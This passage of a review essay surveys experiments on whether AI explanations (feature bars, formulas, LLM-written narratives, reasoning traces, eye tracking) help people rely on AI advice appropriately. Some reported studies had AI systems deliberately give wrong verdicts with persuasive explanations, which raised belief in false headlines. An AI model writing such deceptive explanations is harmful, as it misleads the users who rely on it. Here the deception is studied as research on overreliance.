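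The first experiment had 72 participants in eight groups of nine. Those who saw confidence scores switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the scores switched about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores therefore improved trust calibration, but they did not improve final accuracy. People were less accurate than the AI even on the cases where it was least confident, so when they kept their own answer, it was usually no better than the AI's.

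In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with coloured bars showing how much each fact had pushed the AI's prediction towards a high or a low income. The bars showed Shapley values, which divide an AI's output among the input features according to how much each one contributed. People who saw the bars switched at about the same rate whether the AI's confidence was high or low, much like people who saw only its answer. The bars had no detectable effect on acceptance, either where the AI was usually right or where it was often wrong, and they didn't improve accuracy.

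Only nine people saw the bars, so this is weak evidence that such explanations have no effect. The experiment is more useful for suggesting why they might not help. A reader can work out the AI's confidence by adding up the bars, because those for and against a prediction nearly cancel out when confidence is low. Zhang and colleagues doubt that people without training in machine learning would think of this. They think many would just check whether the longest bar made sense. When the AI predicted a high income, the longest bar was often for being married, which looked just as sensible when confidence was low.

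### Transparent models and large errors

Another way to explain an AI's answer is to show people the whole model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers, who estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a simple formula. The formula added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom, and one version also used six other features. Everyone saw the same facts about the apartments and the same estimates from the formula, but only some people saw the formula itself.

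In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced 12 apartments, the first ten of which were ordinary. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates. Yet they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw only the estimates of the eight-feature version. On average, people would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's estimates.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made the estimate far too high. People who saw the formula could have worked out what had gone wrong, but they corrected the estimate less than people who did not see it. Showing the formula therefore did not change how closely people followed good estimates, but it made them follow a bad one more closely. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the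 two groups did not clearly differ in how far they moved away from the estimate, perhaps because that apartment was less unusual.

The second experiment cut all the prices to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused people, and the results followed the same pattern. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they heard about the model, then saw its estimates and could revise their own. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the model's large errors just as well as everyone else did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had been distracting people from the apartment, and that pricing it first had made them notice the unusual number of bathrooms.

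The fourth experiment tested this by warning half of the 800 participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula corrected the estimate less than those who didn't, as before. Among those who were warned, there was no significant difference. This is good evidence that people were overlooking the unusual combination, and the warning was an easy remedy.

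Anchoring could also have contributed to the first two results. In those experiments, people guessed the model's estimate before giving their own price, and the guess stayed on the screen. People who knew the formula guessed more accurately, which meant guessing higher for the unusual apartment. The fourth experiment left out this step and the effect remained, so anchoring on the guess can't fully explain it.

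Each participant saw only one or two apartments of this kind and received a flat fee, so they had little reason to study the formula closely. Even so, the experiments suggest that an explanation not only takes effort to read but can also distract people from the case itself, where they would have found the error.

### Cars, loans and job applicants

Recent experiments have looked more closely at the decisions that people change. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw Shapley explanations with the AI's answers. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the experimenters altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time. They intended its errors to be easy to spot. They counted how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and from a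 right answer to its wrong one.

On average, people changed 0.6 answers for the better and 1.0 for the worse, so the AI lowered their number of correct answers. Seeing an explanation had little direct connection with either kind of change. Its correlation was 0.04 with helpful changes and 0.11 with harmful ones, and neither is distinguishable from zero in a sample of 200.

Matschak and colleagues nevertheless argue that explanations have two opposing effects on harmful changes. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful changes. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible, and both were linked to more harmful changes. Transparency, trust and responsibility had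 no significant links to helpful changes.

This would help explain why explanations often seem to have no overall effect, and it fits the theory that people read them as a sign of competence. However, the experimenters assigned only the explanations at random. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after the task, so people who had followed the AI may have rated it more highly to make sense of what they had done. The finding is a plausible account of overreliance, but the experiment does not establish that explanations increased it.

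Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, asked whether the type of explanation matters. They reanalysed two of their experiments, in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw how much each feature counted in that case, and others saw a more general summary of the model, such as a set of rules.

When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that people accepted its answer (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting). Feature-based explanations raised the odds by 46% compared with the general summaries. There was no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the feature-based explanations made people more likely to accept the answer or the summaries made them less likely to.

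Cau and Spano examined wrong AI answers in cases where the AI had low confidence. Among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw feature-based explanations copied fewer of these answers than those who saw summaries. Among people with a high need for cognition, those who saw feature-based explanations copied more, which is not what dual-process theory predicts. Cau and Spano suggest that these participants may have used the details to convince themselves that the AI was right, which is closer to the confirmation theory.

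That reversal is fragile, because it rests on 133 decisions and only just reaches statistical significance (*p* = 0.041). The analysis also leaves out the AI's high-confidence errors, which a confidence score can't help people catch.

### Wrong explanations for correct advice

An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. People classified six photographs alone, then twelve with or without help from the AI, then another six alone. The AI's answer was always correct, and its explanations were short sentences about visible features, such as ornaments or windows. In one group, these sentences were wrong about what makes a building belong to the style.

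| Group (40 people each) | Correct before | Correct during the main task | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer with right explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer with wrong explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Since the AI was always right, people's accuracy in the main task is the same as the rate at which they accepted its answers. They accepted significantly fewer answers with wrong explanations than with right ones. This suggests that at least some people took the content of the explanations into account, although acceptance was not significantly lower with wrong explanations than with no explanation. The experiment can't show any effect on overreliance because the AI gave no wrong answers.

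The explanations may matter more for what people learn. At the end of the study, Spitzer and colleagues asked participants to describe the three styles and had a language model grade the descriptions, after checking its grades against those of two people. Participants who had seen wrong explanations scored significantly lower than those who had seen only the AI's answers. An AI that gives wrong explanations could therefore help people with the cases in front of them while leaving them with false ideas about the subject. This would matter most for students and trainees, who will later have to do the work alone.

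Wrong explanations harmed how people described the styles, but it is less clear that they harmed how well people recognised them later. People who had seen wrong explanations classified 63.3% of the final photographs correctly, compared with 72.5% of those who had seen right ones. This difference was not significant, and the second group was already almost seven points ahead before anyone saw the AI. The wrong-explanation group improved by about 11 points from the first test to the last, compared with roughly 14 points in the other two AI groups.

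### Whether people read the explanations

Acceptance rates would look the same whether nobody read an explanation or everyone read it carefully and found nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have ignored the bars. Matschak and colleagues did not measure how people processed the explanations either, and suggest that future studies use eye or mouse tracking.

Bansal and colleagues asked participants to describe how they used the AI, then sorted a sample of the replies. Of those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 9% said they used them to get through the text faster, and 5% to check the AI's reasoning. One participant wrote, "I skimmed his highlighted words." A person who reads this way uses the explanation as a substitute for the review.

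These replies are a rough guide, because people may omit or misremember what they did. When an explanation changes decisions, as the apartment formula did, at least some people must have noticed it, but they may not have understood it. The formula seems to have made decisions worse by distracting people.

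## Experiments with explanations written by language models

When an explanation is only a highlighted word or a coloured bar, people must work out for themselves why the feature matters. A language model can state the reason in sentences, and people like these explanations. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, cite an earlier study in which ordinary users found prose versions of Shapley explanations more convincing than the originals in 93% of cases. But people also liked the hand-picked phrases in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews, and those phrases did not significantly improve their decisions.

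Highlights and bars come from measurements of the model, but a language model usually writes reasons that support its answer and may have played no part in producing it. Many users don't realise this. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 16 people to think aloud while they answered questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its responses explained, more or less faithfully, how it had reached its answers. This misunderstanding may not matter much for catching errors if Fok and Weld are right that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer, whether or not it is faithful.

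### Narratives for income and exam predictions

Marusich and colleagues gave 320 people two-option decisions much like those in the experiments with feature displays. Half the participants judged whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year (the old $50,000 threshold, adjusted for inflation), and half judged whether a secondary school student would pass a course. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, made the predictions and was right about 70% of the time. Participants saw the prediction either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive narrative. For the extreme version, the experimenters asked for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

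One person in the income task, a 28-year-old executive with a university degree and large capital gains, worked only 28 hours a week. The model predicted a high income, and all three narratives gave reasons why the short hours fit that prediction. The neutral one explained that executives often receive bonuses and stock options, while the extreme one described the short hours as "a strategic choice". A bar chart might have shown the hours as evidence against the prediction, but prose can present such evidence as support, so that nothing in the explanation looks inconclusive.

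The narratives did not significantly change people's accuracy (*p* = 0.44) or make their confidence match their accuracy any better. But people who saw neutral narratives followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions. Mildly persuasive narratives had a similar effect, but it was not significant. The effect was weaker for extremely persuasive narratives, perhaps because people did not find them convincing.

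In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some groups more. This would explain why accuracy hardly changed. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people accept five percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, they gain 3.5 points of accuracy on the right ones and lose 1.5 on the wrong ones. The net gain is two points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. If acceptance of wrong predictions rises 2.3 times as much as acceptance of right ones, there is no gain.

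Participants probably did not skip the text. The narratives appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and the answer buttons appeared only once the text was complete. Participants could still look away while they waited, and a flat payment of $5 gave them little reason not to. But those who saw the extreme version took longer to answer even after the text had finished, though they were no more accurate. The extra time suggests that at least some of them were thinking about what they had read.

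### Fluent support for wrong answers

Kim and colleagues followed their interviews with a larger experiment on factual questions. They chose 12 two-option questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each of 308 participants answered eight of them with help from a fictional assistant, which was right half the time. Its answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations. To get explanations for the wrong answers, the researchers asked it why those answers were correct, and they report that its responses resembled those it gave when asked only the question.

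| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The first two gaps are negative because the questions were chosen to mislead, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of both, but more for right answers. This improved the discrimination gap, though Kim and colleagues do not report the difference as significant. It may also have arisen because acceptance of wrong answers had little room to rise, since people who saw only the answer already accepted 78% of them.

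Explanations also led participants to ask fewer follow-up questions. When the assistant was wrong, participants wrote one 65.3% of the time if they saw only its answer and 27.6% of the time if they also saw an explanation. In a real conversation, such a question might have exposed the error.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured how far AI-written explanations shift beliefs. In the study, 1,192 people rated the truth of news headlines or trivia statements from 1 to 5, before and after hearing from an AI. About half of the AI's verdicts were deliberately wrong. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model, added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation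 lowered it by a further 0.72. People who scored well on a test of resisting their first impulse were not significantly better protected.

Wrong explanations also changed people's ratings more than right ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false claims may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people who already think a true headline is probably true can't raise their rating much when an AI argues for it. The headline results are more reliable than the trivia results, because in one trivia example the supposedly deceptive explanation includes the true claim that an aircraft's black box is bright orange.

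The length of an explanation alone can make an answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. In one set of experiments, 179 people saw long explanations, short ones or just a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

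Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the phrase. In a separate set of experiments, people who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. So the internal probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

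An explanation's wording can convey some of the model's confidence to the reader. Steyvers and colleagues selected responses in which the explanation's tone happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability. People judged these answers more accurately. This was a reanalysis of existing responses, though, and no participant used a system whose tone always matched its confidence.

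### Visual puzzles and law school questions

Cohen and colleagues found that prose explanations helped on one kind of task but not on another. In their staged experiment with visual puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Even when the AI's answer was wrong, which is when people most needed help, 33.7% of their answers were correct both before and after they saw the explanation.

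In the second puzzle experiment, people who saw a written rationale accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones (13 of 80). People who saw the AI's probability for each option accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5% (30 of 80). The variation in correction rates across the four groups with AI help fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.055). The rationales also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised image model, and the experimenters chose the puzzles separately for each group. Fluent rationales may make errors harder to notice, but the results could equally reflect the models or the puzzles.

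The explanations clearly helped in the third experiment, which used ten law school admission questions. Eighty students saw answers from ChatGPT-5, which got six right. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's probabilities, its written explanations or short explanations by a human expert, taken from Bansal and colleagues' study.

| Group (20 people each) | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Final accuracy |
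|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Since the AI was right 60% of the time, final accuracy is 0.6 times the acceptance rate for right answers plus 0.4 times the error recovery rate. For the model's explanations, this gives

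0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 53.5% + 19.0% = 72.5%.

This group did 24 points better than the answer-only group. Sixteen of those points came from accepting more right answers and eight from correcting more wrong ones. If the explanations had only made people more willing to agree, people would have corrected fewer wrong answers. The group also beat the AI's own 60%, which no other group did. It probably beat unaided people too, but the experiment had no unaided group, so it does not establish complementary performance.

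The gain in accuracy was statistically significant against every other group. The gain in error recovery (38 corrections out of 80, compared with 22) is less certain. The paper reports exactly the same test result for it as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

### Why logic questions may be different

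Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems. A reader has to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes and positions, whereas a law school question and its explanation are both in prose. A reader told that an option contradicts the second sentence of the passage can check that sentence.

Presenting both the task and the explanation in words can't be enough, however, because Marusich and colleagues' tasks were also in words and their narratives did not help. Whether a student passed can't be determined from the student's record, so a careful reader can agree with every sentence of the narrative and still not know if the prediction is right. The answer to a logic question, by contrast, follows from the text on the screen. This difference fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification.

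It does not explain why the expert's explanations did so much worse on the same questions. The instructions to ChatGPT-5 may help explain the difference. The experimenters asked it to write one or two sentences on how each answer option relates to the argument, and showed participants the unedited explanations. Readers could therefore compare the case for the chosen answer with the case for the other options, much as they could compare the routes to all three exits in Fok and Weld's maze. A model that picks the wrong option may also describe the right one accurately enough for a reader to recognise it. To test this, experimenters could show one group the model's sentences on every option and another group only those on the chosen option.

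Cohen and colleagues retitled the paper in 2026, and its current subtitle, *Different Strategies for Different Tasks*, emphasizes the contrast between the puzzles and the logic questions. As they acknowledge, the experiments also differed in their models, explanations and probabilities, so the results can't show that the task caused the contrast. The participants were university students in science and technology who earned ten shekels for each correct answer, so they may have read more carefully than crowd workers paid a flat fee.

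### Contradictions, sources and quoted clues

Some explanations contain inconsistencies that could alert readers to a wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the wrong answer to the Brazil question was "yes", but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, from which readers could work out that the share was roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

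That drop is substantial, and noticing a contradiction takes no outside knowledge, but most people still accepted the answer. The experimenters did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Danry and colleagues similarly report that explanations whose conclusion did not follow from their reasons were less effective at making people believe false headlines, but made no significant difference to belief in true ones.

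Sources let people check an answer against something other than the explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to an answer with no explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten. Adding an explanation instead raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources that language models give.

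Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. Those who opened links also spent about twice as long on each question. They may be more careful in general, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the fall in overreliance.

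An explanation can also point to evidence in the question itself. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players over 24 games. For each question the teams answered together, the human players first agreed on their own answer, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems before giving a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Choosing between the two AI answers at random would have scored 59.4%, and even picking the correct one whenever there was one would have scored 77.6%, so this is a clear case of complementary performance.

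When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In one game, one system agreed with the players with 95% confidence, and another disagreed with 80% confidence. One player trusted the second system's citation more because it came from the question's text, and the team switched to that system's answer, which was right.

Explanations probably account for only a small part of the teams' success. Gor and colleagues had someone watch the recordings and note why teams revised their answers. In 54.8% of cases the reason was agreement between the AI systems, and in 4.4% it was an explanation. The 12% figure is also a correlation, and a system that cites good evidence may be better in other ways or may be answering easier questions.

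The players sometimes responded to the wrong features of an explanation. Gor and colleagues used a language model to rate how well each explanation reflected an understanding of the question, and this rating alone predicted with 76% accuracy whether the answer was correct. The players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Grounding in evidence was the only feature that ranked high both as a predictor of correctness and as an influence on the players' choices.

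The games also offer some support for the confirmation theory. When one AI system repeated the players' wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. But this need not be a bias, because agreement between the players and one of the systems is also reasonable evidence for their answer.

### Reasoning traces

Many recent language models write a long chain of intermediate text, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. It looks like a record of the model's thinking, and some products display it or a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether traces help people judge answers they can't easily check themselves. They recruited 125 people with a secondary school education and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from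 an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered half of these correctly. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong.

The study had five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, one saw the full trace, and one saw a summary of the trace. The other two saw arguments that another model had written afterwards. One of these groups saw an argument for the answer, and the other saw arguments both for and against it.

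| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The figures reported by Palod and colleagues do not support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so the gap between the two acceptance rates was as large as with two-sided arguments. One-sided arguments also widened the gap, although they raised overreliance by about four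 points. The paper's own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group that received no explanation.

The two-sided arguments had the lowest overreliance, but the seven-point difference could easily be chance, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. If the difference is real, two-sided arguments look like the best choice when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. The apparent benefit of the traces could also be chance.

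A trace might help people who can't solve the problem themselves by revealing when the model is having difficulty. *ReTrace* (2025) describes a small study of ways to display traces as diagrams. Some participants grew more doubtful after seeing repeated self-checks and signs of hesitation in the trace. Most of the others trusted the answer more because they felt they understood it better. The study can't show which reaction served people better, because the questions were so easy that people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly even with the raw trace.

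Palod and colleagues' participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83.0% of the time and the traces only 56.5%, although the model that wrote the arguments had not produced the answers. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they found helpful, and judged 55.8% of those answers correctly. They accepted only 35.6% of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful, and judged 66.7% of those answers correctly, since most were wrong. People may therefore have taken a confusing trace as a warning. But they rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

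## What people look at: reading times, hidden checks and eye tracking

People who rate an explanation after making a decision may only be justifying that decision. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of reading that don't depend on what people report. They time people's reading, hide instructions in the explanations to see who follows them, or track people's eyes. An eye tracker records fixations, the brief pauses when the eye rests on one spot. To interpret fixations, researchers rely on the eye-mind hypothesis, the idea that people are usually thinking about whatever they are looking at. Wang (2026) reviews this hypothesis in *Is explanation the cure?*, a doctoral thesis on recommender systems.

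These measures are better at ruling out reading than at confirming it. Someone who decides within two seconds can't have read a long paragraph, but someone who looks at it for a minute may be thinking it over, struggling with it or daydreaming. Wang notes that very long viewing times can indicate difficulty rather than understanding. The slow responses to extremely persuasive narratives in Marusich and colleagues' experiment may be an example.

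### An instruction that most people missed

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations but ended up investigating whether people had read them at all. Participants recruited online predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that struggling students could get extra help. For each student, participants saw a table of facts such as grades, family background and unpaid fees. The workflow had two steps, and the AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

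The analysis covers 283 people. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other three also saw a feature-based explanation, shown as highlights in the table, a bar chart or text written by ChatGPT.

In a second round of data collection, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling people to choose the wrong option, against both the data and the AI's answer. The final questionnaire also contained an ordinary attention check, and the researchers excluded the 8.7% of people who failed it. Of those who passed, 87% did not follow the hidden instruction.

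The 87% figure comes from a single case, which turned out to be the easiest of the 15. Everyone who saw the instruction had already chosen the correct answer, and the AI had agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. Some people may also have read it and refused to enter an answer they knew was wrong. For these reasons, the 87% is not an estimate of how often people skip explanations in general.

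People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. The median time between seeing the AI's answer and making a final choice was 5.9 seconds. One of the text explanations is about 270 words long, which would take over a minute to read at an ordinary speed of four words a second.

That text begins with the student's good exam results and doesn't mention until the last paragraph that being male counted slightly against him. Designers hope explanations will expose reasons like this, which may be discriminatory. A person who stopped after the first few sentences would have seen only sensible reasons, like the reader of the book review who stopped at the highlighted praise.

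However, people who made their final choice within two seconds were right more often (75.1%) than those who took more than 20 seconds (66.8%). Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5% before people saw the AI's answer to 72.3% afterwards. Spillner and colleagues conclude that a glance at the AI's answer and explanation must often have been enough to learn something useful.

The explanations may not have contributed to this. Someone who copied the AI's answers without reading the explanations would have been right 73% of the time. Quick decisions were also more common when the AI agreed with the person, and an answer both reached separately is more likely to be right. The slow decisions probably included more of the hard cases. The timing results therefore suggest that people lost little by skipping the explanations, at least on this task.

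### Reading more when the AI disagrees

People took about half as long (54%) to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. They took longer when the explanation contained more information. The times below are calculated from Spillner and colleagues' statistical model, which has a baseline of about four seconds for someone who sees an AI answer that contradicts their own and no explanation.

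| What people saw | Typical time if the AI disagreed | Typical time if the AI agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Answer and highlights | 8 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Answer and bar chart | 13 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Answer and text | 16 seconds | 9 seconds |

Even people with no explanation to read took longer when the AI disagreed, so some of the extra time must have gone into deciding whether to change their minds. But the explanation added about 12 seconds to the decision when the AI disagreed and only about 7 when it agreed. This comparison relies on the statistical model's assumption that agreement shortens all the times by the same proportion, though the researchers found no significant departures from it. Even in 16 seconds, people could read only about a quarter of a 270-word text.

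The confirmation theory predicts this pattern, but reading selectively can also be a sensible use of time. In this study, people were right 65.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%. If their errors are independent, they are right about 84% of the time when they agree. When they disagree, the AI is right about 59% of the time and the person 41%. A person who has time to check only some answers should start with the disagreements, because those are much more uncertain.

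The drawback is that people rarely catch mistakes they share with the AI. On the same assumptions, the person and the AI would both be wrong in about 9 cases out of 100. The real number could easily be higher, because some students' futures are hard for anyone to predict. Yet in only 0.68% of cases did people abandon a first choice that the AI had confirmed. Even an explanation that clearly exposed a shared mistake would help little if people stopped reading once they saw that the AI agreed with them.

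This also makes other experiments harder to interpret. If people mostly ignore explanations when the AI agrees with them, an experiment where the AI usually agrees will show little difference between good and bad explanations. Spillner and colleagues make a similar point about tasks where people quickly form an opinion. They suspect that the same thing happens in one-step workflows, where people may have a first answer in mind without recording it.

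### Longer explanations and changes of mind

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and they were wrong, and 34% of the time if it was wrong and they were right. They could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they still often kept their own mistakes or adopted the AI's.

People switched more often after seeing texts and bar charts, the formats they spent the most time on. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with the text and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. Spillner and colleagues write that people were 6.5 and 4.9 times "as likely" to switch, which overstates the effect because these are odds ratios. In the model, a person without AI experience has about a 36% chance of switching after seeing only the answer and about a 79% chance with the text, a little more than double. The estimate is also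 very imprecise. The confidence interval for the text runs from 2.0 to 21.7, which corresponds to a chance of switching between 53% and 93% if the 36% is right. The highlights had no significant effect.

The text seems to have persuaded people with no experience of AI almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. They switched to 76.7% of the AI's right answers and 73.3% of its wrong ones. People with AI experience who saw the text switched to 51.1% of the right answers and 36.9% of the wrong ones. But experienced people who saw the bar charts switched to more of the wrong answers (59.0%) than the right ones (53.0%), so these results don't consistently show that experience helps people read explanations critically.

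These subgroup results could partly be due to chance. The AI made only four errors per participant, and participants could switch to a wrong answer only when they had first chosen correctly. The researchers compared these rates by eye instead of testing them statistically, and they planned the whole analysis after seeing that people had hardly read the explanations.

The comparison between formats is also weak because the groups differed in more than the format of the explanation. The answer-only and highlight groups took part in the first round, and the text and bar chart groups in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers replaced an AI whose answers they had fixed in advance with a simple trained model, and began excluding people who failed the attention check. The increase in switching is plausible, since neutral narratives also made people follow the AI more often in Marusich and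 colleagues' experiment, but its size is uncertain.

People who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to give it up. They may have grown attached to it, as the researchers suggest, or they may have had better reasons for it. If attachment is the cause, a two-step workflow could reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

### Doctors' eyes on safe and unsafe advice

An eye tracker can show whether someone is reading the explanation or has gone back to the case, which a timer can't. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital's simulation suite. Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each one, the doctor examined a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, then prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug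 that raises blood pressure. After that, a large screen showed an AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctor could revise the prescription.

The AI was fictional, and for two of the six patients it recommended dangerously high or low doses. Doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations, compared with 704 when it was safe. They averaged 94 fixations on the explanations for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

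Doctors may have turned to the explanations more when something looked wrong. Fixations on the explanations were 25% higher for unsafe advice, fairly close to the 37% increase for the whole screen. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect a difference of this size.

A bigger problem is that each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The researchers did this to keep the experiment simple, so the explanations contained no new warning sign when the advice became dangerous. Doctors could still notice that a dose was extreme, or that the explanations did not justify it. They may have looked longer at the screen because they had already recognised a bad dose, in which case the extra looking did not help them catch the error.

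The doctors' opinions of the explanations did not match where they looked. One of the four explanations listed the past cases that had most influenced the AI. Doctors rated its usefulness at 1.4 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. Yet relative to its size on the screen, they looked at it more than at any of the others, about six times as much as chance would predict. They looked least at a graphic of the most important features, about three times as much as chance would predict. Nagendran and colleagues point out that text takes longer to process than a graphic, so gaze partly measures how much there is to read.

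The doctors may have given the AI less attention than their fixations suggest. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, and the doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's screen and its explanations, compared with 12 while looking at the patient, the monitor and the chart. Neither blinking nor the number of fixations predicted how far the doctors moved their doses towards the AI's.

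### Attention taken from the case

Explanations may also draw attention away from the case itself. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers or their assistants. The tool suggested changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. Eye-tracking glasses recorded participants' gaze as they considered six suggestions with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without one.

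| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of looking time on the suggestions | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Median share of looking time on the schedule | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Average suggestions accepted, of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |

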